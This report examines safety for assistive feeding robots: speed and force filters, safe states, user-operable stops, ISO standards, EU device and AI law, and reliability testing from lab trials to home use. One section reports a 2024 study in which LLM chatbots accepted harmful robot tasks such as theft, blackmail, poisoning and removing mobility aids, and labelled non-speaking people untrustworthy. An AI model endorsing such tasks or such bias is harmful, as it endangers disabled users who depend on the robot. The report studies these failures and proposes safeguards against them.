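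Suppose a fork is moving straight towards a woman's face, and the designers want it to stay at least 5 cm away until she is ready. If d is the distance in centimetres, then h = d − 5. The margin shrinks at the fork's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 5). With γ at 2 per second and a joystick command of 20 cm/s, the filter does this:

| Distance | Highest permitted speed | Speed of the fork |
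|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 40 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 15 cm | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 6 cm | 2 cm/s | 2 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 |

The filter doesn't change her command while the fork is more than 15 cm from her face, whereas linear blending would alter it throughout the movement. She can also pull the fork back at any speed. But if the camera overestimates the distance by 3 cm, the fork will stop 2 cm from her face instead of 5.

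The filter also accounts for the user's own movement. If her head comes forward at 15 cm/s when the fork is 10 cm away, the highest permitted speed is 10 − 15 = −5 cm/s, so the fork has to retreat. Retreating is right if she is having a spasm but wrong if she is leaning forward to take the bite. The filter should therefore limit force instead of distance once she signals that she is ready.

For a limit of 1 N, h = 1 − F, where F is the current force. If fork and lip together push back with k newtons for each centimetre of movement, the condition becomes v ≤ γ(1 − F)/k. At 0.5 N with a soft fork (k = 2), the fork may advance at up to 0.5 cm/s. If the combination is ten times as stiff, the limit falls to 0.05 cm/s. Soft tools therefore let the arm move faster within the same force limit.

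### When stopping is unsafe

Most safeguards respond to trouble by stopping the arm. That works well in a factory, where a worker can step back, but it can be dangerous for someone who can't move away:

| Situation | Danger if the arm simply stops | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Fork in the mouth | She coughs or has a spasm against a rigid fork | Yield to her movement, then withdraw slowly |
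| Robot holding up her arm to dress her | Her arm hangs at a painful angle | Keep supporting it and lower it gently |
| Hot drink tilted at her lips | The drink keeps pouring | Turn the cup upright, then move it away |
| Empty gripper above the table | Very little | Stop |

Cutting the power can be worse than stopping, because a robot arm without brakes may fall, along with whatever it is holding. A button that cuts the power also prevents the robot from making any of the better responses in the table. FEAST gives both the user and the experimenter a button that puts the robot into a safe state, but reserves the Kinova arm's own emergency stop for the experimenter. That is sensible in a study, but a household has no experimenter to press the emergency stop.

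The arm might hit something as it withdraws, so FEAST uses only tested positions. Designers could give each step of a task a tested way to withdraw, so that the software doesn't have to work one out in an emergency.

### An emergency stop the user can operate

An ordinary emergency stop is a red button pressed by hand. The Washington robot instead uses a standard accessibility button, mounted where the user can press it. FEAST's button takes very little force to press and is within the user's reach. For someone who can't use their hands, the switch might have to sit beside their head or respond to their breath.

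The stop should also be separate from the channel the user relies on for ordinary commands. The Washington list of off-nominal events includes failure of the device that runs the robot's web app and failure of voice control in a noisy room. If a user could stop the arm only through one of these, its failure would disable the stop along with her other commands. But a person with a single reliable movement has no second channel, and a cough or a spasm can prevent that movement just when she needs it.

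A robot can instead require a continuous signal from the user, as the EDAN wheelchair robot does, and stop when the user relaxes. Holding a signal for a whole meal would be exhausting, so designers could require it only for the last 10 cm of the robot's approach to the mouth. At 5 cm a second, that takes two seconds per bite. A long spasm could still hold the signal on, which is one reason to keep the force limits.

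A user should be able to restart the robot as well as stop it. Of the eight feeding systems that Nanavati and colleagues compared, all let the user stop the robot, but two wheelchair-mounted research systems didn't let her restart it. If she has to wait for someone else to resume the meal after every stop, she may hesitate to stop the robot.

### Language models that plan for the robot

Force limits and filters do not prevent harm from a plan that the robot carries out gently. A robot tidying a bedroom could put the user's call button on a high shelf without pressing hard on anything.

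In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots available in December 2023 whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot, including harmful ones such as theft, blackmail and poisoning. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids and putting the aids in a corner.

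The wording of the task made a large difference. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. When the researchers asked only how feasible the tasks were, the chatbots made errors on about a fifth of all tasks, including harmless ones. Asking about acceptability as well reduced this to about an eighth. In a separate test of bias, models labelled "mute" people untrustworthy. A planner with this bias might give more weight to what a carer says than to the wishes of a user who doesn't speak.

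These chatbots are very old by now, and the researchers ran each prompt only once per condition, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. The chatbots also rated descriptions of tasks and did not control a robot. Even the mobility-aid task is not always harmful, since carers often move a wheelchair out of the way once its user is in bed. It is harmful when done without permission, and Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot should do it only if the owner agrees.

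A better model would probably detect more of these cases, but it would still need input on whether the user has agreed. A simple rule outside the model would help. The robot could keep a list of things that it never moves out of reach without the user's confirmation, such as her wheelchair, call button, communication tablet and the robot's stop switch. Azeem and colleagues also suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe everywhere, it may be appropriate to validate a robot only for particular settings. For a feeding robot, that could mean a fixed set of tools and movements, with the model choosing among them.

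### Safety standards

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that physically assist people at home, and its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Jenamani and colleagues checked FEAST against it clause by clause. The assessment was their own, and for many clauses they only refer to the arm manufacturer's user guide, but it shows what the standard requires of a robot that adapts to its user.

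Developers must consider wrong decisions by the software, sudden movements by people, and differences in users' knowledge and physical condition. They must also work out how much contact force is acceptable. At start-up, the robot must test its safety functions and begin with restricted speed and force. FEAST won't start unless its watchdog is running.

By mid-2026 ISO had a second edition in final draft, awaiting formal approval. It covers service robots more broadly, in homes and businesses, and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. But it is not intended for medical applications, so manufacturers that sell a robot arm as a medical device may have to rely mainly on medical standards.

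Engineers also refer to the force limits for collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories. Nanavati and colleagues say their own limits are far lower. A limit for factory workers is a poor guide to what is safe for someone who may not feel the contact and can't pull away. In 2025, the industrial standard, ISO 10218, received its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* adds that the new edition includes cybersecurity requirements, which seem at least as important for a robot that puts a fork in someone's mouth.

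### Device, machinery and AI law

The US Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices into three classes, with Class I for the lowest risk. Fairman and colleagues report that the Obi feeding robot is Class I both in the United States and under the EU's medical device regulation. For recalls, Class I instead means the highest risk, as in the Jaco's recall over a fire risk. Most Class I devices reach the US market without the regulator reviewing them first, so the class alone doesn't show that anyone outside the company has examined the software. A feeder that locates the user's face and learns her habits might not qualify for the same class as Obi.

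In the European Union, a medical device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than the medical device requirements. New machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) exempts machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories. Researchers who take a prototype into someone's home probably can't rely on that exemption.

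The regulation also defines a "substantial modification", which can be a change to the software alone. The change must occur after the sale, be neither foreseen nor planned by the manufacturer, and create a new hazard or increase an existing risk enough to require certain extra protective measures. A robot that learns to stop 6 cm from the mouth instead of 7 cm would not meet this definition if its manufacturer had planned for that range. Third-party software that doubles the arm's speed might meet it if the arm then needed a new protective device.

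The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI that serves as a safety component of a product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act and narrowed this category. AI now counts as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that solely assists the user or automates a task doesn't count.

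FEAST's check on where a head may be seems to have a safety function. The software that steers the fork looks more like user assistance, although an error in it could put the fork in the user's eye. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the exclusion for user assistance more narrowly, as covering assistance whose failure poses no risk to health or safety. On that reading, the steering software might also have a safety function. Manufacturers have an incentive to choose the reading that spares them extra work, so regulators should settle the question with an example about robots that touch people.

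The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products will not apply until 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among these products. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the European Commission has until the same date to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared.

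Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers without firm protection for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to show why. Someone using a robot at home would be in a weaker position than the forklift driver, who has a safety representative. FEAST already logs its detections, actions and failed safety checks, so keeping such a record is feasible.

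The legal definition of a modification covers changes to the machine but not to its user. A woman with ALS may be able to press the stop switch in spring but not in autumn, even though the robot and its paperwork are the same. The start-up test could include having her press the switch before each meal. If she can't press it in time, the robot should stay away from her mouth until someone moves the switch or finds her another way to stop the arm, unless she has already decided what should happen in that case.

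## How reliability is tested, from the laboratory to the home

A start-up test can show that the stop switch works before a meal. It can't show how often the robot will drop food, misjudge where the user's mouth is or hurt her over a year of meals. Developers estimate those rates by testing in stages, and each stage adds conditions that the previous one left out:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
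|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software errors and collisions, over thousands of runs with nobody at risk | Real food, real light and real people |
| Non-disabled volunteers | Hardware faults and confusing screens | Spasms, fatigue and slow input channels |
| Disabled users in a laboratory | Whether the intended users can operate the robot | Clutter, company and daily routines |
| Public places | Noise, ordinary meals and onlookers | Beds, long use and setup by carers |
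| Homes | Whether the robot fits into someone's life | Rare injuries, unless many people use it for a long time |

Home deployments of physically assistive robots are "few and far between", according to *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots*, a 2025 doctoral thesis.

### From simulators to disabled users in the laboratory

Engineers have built simulators for care robots, such as RCareWorld, which Nanavati and colleagues cite. A simulator can repeat a bite 300,000 times without hurting anyone, but it contains only the problems its designers thought of. During the University of Washington's home trial of a feeding robot, damage to a screw hole shifted the robot's camera. An error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) could put the fork 5 mm off centre, enough to make food roll away. Engineers would have been unlikely to anticipate this problem, though they could easily add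 it to a simulator afterwards.

Testing with non-disabled volunteers is an easy way to find ordinary faults. Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, tested a PR2 robot that finds the user's mouth with a camera and puts a spoon or fork inside it. Nine students ate about 60 bites each. Park also ate lunch or dessert with the robot on 22 days, and 16 of 444 feeding attempts failed (3.6%). The causes included a camera fault, a frozen system, colliding tools and false alarms from the fault-detection software. Few volunteers would come back for 22 days, so it makes sense for developers to test on themselves, though they know better than other users what the robot is about to do.

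Eight people with motor impairments then used the robot in the laboratory, and it fed them successfully in 99 of 100 attempts. The one failure happened when a participant pressed the stop button by accident. The researchers had planned 20 bites per person, or 160 in total.

The disabled participants also noticed different things from the students. The students were neutral on whether the robot was fast enough, while the disabled participants were mostly satisfied with about the same speed. One woman felt threatened at first when the thick arm came towards her. Another, whose fingers were numb, had trouble with the touchscreen.

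The 99% figure comes from easy conditions. Nobody in the group had difficulty eating the yoghurt and fruit, and an experimenter always stood ready to stop the robot. The researchers had also made the failure detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms. The trial shows that the PR2 could deliver soft food reliably, but it barely tests whether the robot would detect a failure.

Some researchers let disabled people operate a robot remotely. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak, 2023), 10 people with motor impairments and 13 people without them controlled a Stretch robot in a real kitchen, and everyone completed all the tasks. This kind of study tests people's real input methods without putting them at risk, so it can't measure physical safety.

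### Six meals outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues tested the Washington robot in two studies, which they published in 2025. Each bite takes four steps:

1. The user taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate. The software draws three possible outlines of it, and the user picks one.
2. The robot chooses one of seven fork movements according to how the food looks, and it improves these choices with experience.
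3. The arm lifts the fork to a resting position, where the user decides whether to eat the bite or try again.
4. The arm moves to where its camera can see the user's face, then takes the fork in a straight line to the mouth.

Five newcomers and Jonathan Ko, a community researcher with a high spinal cord injury, each ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a campus cafeteria. All six need a caregiver's help to eat.

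| User | Bites eaten | Successful pick-ups | Median time per bite | Problems the user solved | Times researchers stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 | 79% | 2 min 26 s | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | 24 | 65% | 1 min 10 s | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | 31 | 69% | 1 min 0 s | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | 30 | 88% | 1 min 10 s | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | 23 | 79% | 1 min 15 s | 5 | 1 |
| Ko | 14 | 78% | 1 min 41 s | 3 | 2 |

A pick-up counted as successful if the food was on the fork at the end. Across all six meals, 137 of 182 attempts (75%) succeeded. That is slightly below the 80% that an earlier study found sufficient for practical use, although the University of Washington reports about 80% for main dishes. Transfers, in which the robot had to stop where the user could eat the bite, succeeded 94% of the time for P1 and every time for the others.

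A missed pick-up mostly delays the meal. At a 65% success rate, the user needs about 1.5 attempts for each bite (1 / 0.65), and at 88% about 1.1. The interventions are a bigger worry, because a user eating alone would have had to find another solution or stop eating. Researchers stepped in at every meal, 24 times in all, or about once every 12 minutes. Fifteen interventions were physical, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper, and nine involved the software.

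Users varied widely in how many problems they could fix themselves. P1 solved eight of nine through the app, but P2 solved only two of twelve. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text seems to swap the two users.) P4's total of 22 is high because pop-ups kept covering the screen. The researchers had not shown the newcomers how to change the robot's settings or steer the arm directly, so a trained user might have needed less help.

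The meals were also slow. People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. P1 used voice control and Ko used a mouth joystick, and neither works while the user is chewing or talking. P1 also used an earlier version of the robot, which the team then made 66% faster.

Users nevertheless rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, and five of the six felt confident they would stay safe. Usability grades ranged from F to A+. The F came from participant P3, who already has a way of feeding himself that does much of what the robot does.

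### Ten meals at home

The team had planned its first home trial with Tyler Schrenk, the community researcher who helped list what could go wrong during a meal. Schrenk died a few months before the trial, and his friend Ko continued the work. Ko used the robot for two meals a day over five days. He spent three days in his wheelchair and two in bed, because he can't sit up on consecutive days.

Ko fed himself all ten meals, but the software was less reliable than on campus. On its own, it picked up at least 80% of the bites in only five meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth in only six. In the first study, it had hardly ever failed to bring food to the mouth. At home, lamps, windows and shiny surfaces interfered with the face detector, and his laptop, mouth joystick and stop button left the arm so little room that he compared moving it to "threading a needle".

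He found a way round each problem:

- Before every meal he checked the arm's saved positions and adjusted them. He tried out movements until the arm kept well clear of his laptop.
- When reflections on his forehead caused false detections, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head.
- Sometimes the software rejected every route to the food because a joint would have turned too far. He steered the arm to a different starting point and let the software try again.
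- When the fork was off centre, he let the software bring it above the food, then paused it and steered the rest of the way.
- When face detection kept failing, he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many commands, so he changed the resting position until turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. After that he needed only one button press.

Ko said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept repeating a failed movement. His experience is good evidence that direct control makes a robot more dependable as well as more satisfying to use. But he had worked with the team before the trial, and a newcomer might not have thought of moving the resting position.

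The home trial also showed which meals the robot suited. Ko ate dinner in front of the television, with a caregiver who was also eating, and while a caregiver did the laundry. He couldn't eat while working, because he writes by dictation and can't read his screen while watching the fork. He thought eating while working might have gone better without researchers waiting for him, because he could have taken a bite every half hour.

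Ko's caregivers were concerned about the foods the robot couldn't pick up and the time it took to set up. Ko said it would be reasonable for them to feed him instead if setup took too long. The researchers did most of the setup during the trial, so the trial can't show how often a busy household would set up the robot itself.

### Longer stays and more users

The longest home deployments of the Stretch robot were with Henry Evans and his wife Jane. During a 14-week project, the occupational therapist V Nguyen lived with them twice, for two weeks each time. Nguyen reports in *Summer Research on In-Home Use by Henry Evans* that Henry fed himself and gave Jane a rose during the first stay. During the second, Nguyen reports, he drove the robot down the hall and turned on the printer for the first time since his stroke, to print her a romantic poem. He also played cards on his own team instead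 of joining someone else's, using a card holder Nguyen made from packaging foam and rubber bands.

*Robots for Humanity* (Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes three further one-week sessions with a newer Stretch, in which the researchers changed the controls in response to Henry's feedback. *Independence in the Home* (2023) reports that he also tested a head-worn controller at home for seven days. Before these studies, Park and colleagues had taken a PR2 to his house for three days, where he used it to feed himself yoghurt more than 130 times without a failure, at about 78 seconds a bite.

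These stays help show which tasks matter and which tools are missing, but they are a poor basis for estimating reliability for other people because they all involve the same household and a man who has taken part in robotics studies since 2010. Nguyen's accounts also describe what Henry achieved but not how often the robot failed. The man who controlled a Stretch with muscle sensors for 12 days was also an experienced participant, and researchers were close by.

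A robot's performance in one home is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of trials of chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them. Without the company's data on human behaviour, they completed 9%. The robots weren't touching anyone during these chores, and a failed attempt to make a bed is harmless.

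The one-week trial of the Obi3 feeder by Fairman and colleagues had 15 users, far more than the Washington home trial. Each used the feeder for at least five meals, in everyday places such as homes, schools and clinics. Their average difficulty in feeding themselves fell from 3.80 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete impairment). The improvement is too large to dismiss, but nobody has validated the scale, which was developed for clinical use with Obi, and the therapists who gave the ratings were also participants in the study.

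No one reported a malfunction, but some people complained that the spoon often came up empty. The researchers didn't measure how much people ate or how long it took, so the study can't show how often this happened. One adult compared the device to a briefcase that takes up half the table and would not take it to a restaurant. The study also excluded new users in California, where the state requires a 30-day trial that would have provided better evidence than a week of use.

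The Swiss trial planned by Fosbrooke and colleagues sets its pass mark in advance, which makes a poor result harder to explain away. Up to 15 people with tetraplegia will each use a wheelchair-mounted arm for six days. They will try to pick something up, drink and push a button, first without the arm, then after at least 45 minutes of training with it, and again at the end. The arm will pass if participants can do at least two of the tasks independently in 70% of attempts, rate it as usable and don't report excessive workload.

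This is a reasonable standard for a prototype but a low one for daily life. An arm could pass even if nobody managed to drink with it. The pass mark also sets no limit on injuries, though the researchers will monitor for them. The trial excludes people with certain progressive conditions, so it will provide little evidence about users whose abilities are declining. At Cybathlon 2024, a public competition for assistive technology, an early version of the arm completed ten everyday tasks, including fetching a parcel from a mailbox. But as *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) points out, competitions can't always reproduce the difficulties of a real home.

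### What small trials can show about injury

Suppose that each bite has a probability p of injuring the user. The chance of getting through n bites without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with an injury-free trial, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Nanavati and colleagues mention no injuries in the 137 bites of their first study. By this rule, the study excludes only rates above 3/137, or about 2%. A person who takes 30 bites at each of three meals a day takes 32,850 a year:

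| Bites without an injury | Highest rate still possible | Injuries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 in 46 | About 720 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 400 | About 82 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 3 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One every three years |

The Washington robot would probably injure its user far less often than twice a day, but the trial is too small to show it. The second row is roughly the number of feeding attempts in all the PR2 trials combined. Even if every attempt was harmless, there would still be a great deal of doubt about the injury rate.

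Eating 300,000 bites at the pace of the campus meals would take about 450 days without a break. A hundred people using the robot at home for every meal would reach that number in about five weeks. If one of them was injured, the trial would need about 474,000 bites to support the same conclusion.

The rule also assumes that every bite is equally risky. A hundred people who swallow normally could take 300,000 bites safely, and we would still learn almost nothing about the risk to someone who often chokes. Whether an injury rate is acceptable also depends on how risky it is to be fed by a caregiver instead. Nanavati and colleagues asked users whether they felt safe with the robot and with their caregivers, but comparing actual injury rates would require a similarly large number of bites fed by caregivers.

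Developers can show a lower risk with fewer test bites by testing the danger and the safeguard separately. If the fork never approaches too fast or too far in 300 bites, such approaches probably happen in fewer than 1% of bites. If the force limit then stops the fork in all of 3,000 deliberate collisions with a dummy, it probably fails less than once in 1,000. Multiplying these estimates puts the chance of both happening in the same bite below 1 in 100,000 after 3,300 tests, with about 90% confidence because either estimate could be wrong. The calculation fails if the same fault causes the bad approach and disables the force limit. The 1% may also be too low, since Ko sometimes didn't trust the fork near his eyes.

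### Detecting failures and measuring success

The PR2's failure detector compares readings from six kinds of sensor with those from normal feeding. If they differ too much, the robot pauses and moves its arm back, while another program estimates which of 12 common causes led to the problem. A less sensitive detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. Researchers should therefore report both false alarms and missed failures at the setting that disabled participants used.

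A detector is also more useful if it tells the user what went wrong. Nanavati and colleagues say that their system still needs to explain its errors and how users or caregivers can fix them. Such explanations could have let users fix some of the problems that led to the 24 interventions themselves.

Success rates are easy to compare but depend on what counts as an attempt. The number of times someone has to intervene is more informative for anyone who hopes to be left alone with the robot, provided researchers also record how long each recovery took. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging recovery times from the start, along with faults such as lost network connections, because long deployments reveal maintenance problems that short ones rarely do.

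Workload scores can be misleadingly low when someone other than the user fixes problems. P2 rated the workload at 29 out of 100, below the usual average of 37, but researchers had intervened ten times.

Scales of independence measure whether someone still has to be there, which is what matters most to many families. An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised Ko's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision" on a scale used by Medicare, the American public health insurer. At that level, a caregiver stands by to help now and then. This is a real improvement for Ko, but the caregiver still can't leave the house during meals, though they can do something nearby, such as laundry. Obi3's average score of 0.60 can't be compared with this result because it comes from a different scale.

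None of these measures directly records whether the robot did what the user wanted. Ko's five goals did record this, and he achieved three of them. In the home tests for *Beyond Cybathlon*, which used a four-legged robot, the operator chose some of the tasks himself. The researchers also asked him whether he would prefer help from a robot or a human, and whether the time taken was reasonable. Any trial could include such questions, which take little time to ask.

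### Monitoring robots after sale

Only robots in daily use will serve hundreds of thousands of bites. Fairman and colleagues report that the main American and European databases of medical device problems contain no reports of injuries or similar events for Obi. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many bites Obi has served.

The Swiss arm will send the researchers a daily log of how, when and where the participant used it. A thousand feeding robots with similar logs would record about 33 million bites a year, along with every emergency stop and every time the force limit cut in. If stops or force-limit activations became more frequent after a software update, the manufacturer could spot the problem before anyone got hurt.

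Logs can't record every injury, since a user may choke on a bite that the robot delivered correctly. She needs a simple way to report harm, such as an on-screen button she can select with her usual input device. The logs also reveal when she eats, how much and perhaps who is with her. She should be able to see them and refuse to share them without losing the use of the robot.

### Retesting a robot that its user has changed

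A test result applies to the robot as it was configured during the test, but users change the settings. Five settings with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, too many to test each one with 300,000 bites. There doesn't seem to be an established procedure for testing a robot whose settings change after the test.

A manufacturer could test the extremes first, because if the fork stays within its force limit at the highest speed and the shortest distance, it probably will at milder settings. About a dozen well-chosen combinations are also enough to test every pair of levels, which would reveal problems caused by two settings interacting, but not those that arise only when three do.

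Ko's single button press shows why testing each setting alone isn't enough. The designers let him move the resting position and turn a joint directly, but they did not anticipate that he could combine the two to bring the fork to his mouth without the face detector. This was sensible in bad light. But the robot allows less force when it approaches the face than during most other movements, so someone should check which limit applies when the user steers the fork to his mouth himself.

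The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Order of bites or colours on the screen | Nothing |
| Speed, distance or arm position within the tested range | A run without food |
| A setting outside that range, a new wheelchair or a new input device | A supervised meal |
| A software update that affects movement | The manufacturer's tests, then a run without food on the user's own settings |

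The PR2's screen already offered a run without food, and Ko tried out new arm positions in much the same way. Before such a run, the user could also say what she expects the robot to do. If the fork then stops somewhere she didn't expect, either the setting is wrong or she has misunderstood it, and she should find out before there is food on the fork. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* uses a related measure, comparing how people predict a robot will perform with how it performs.

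Manufacturers could avoid much of this work by restoring the factory settings with every update. Their own tests would then apply again, but Ko would have to work out how to get the arm past his laptop before he could have breakfast.
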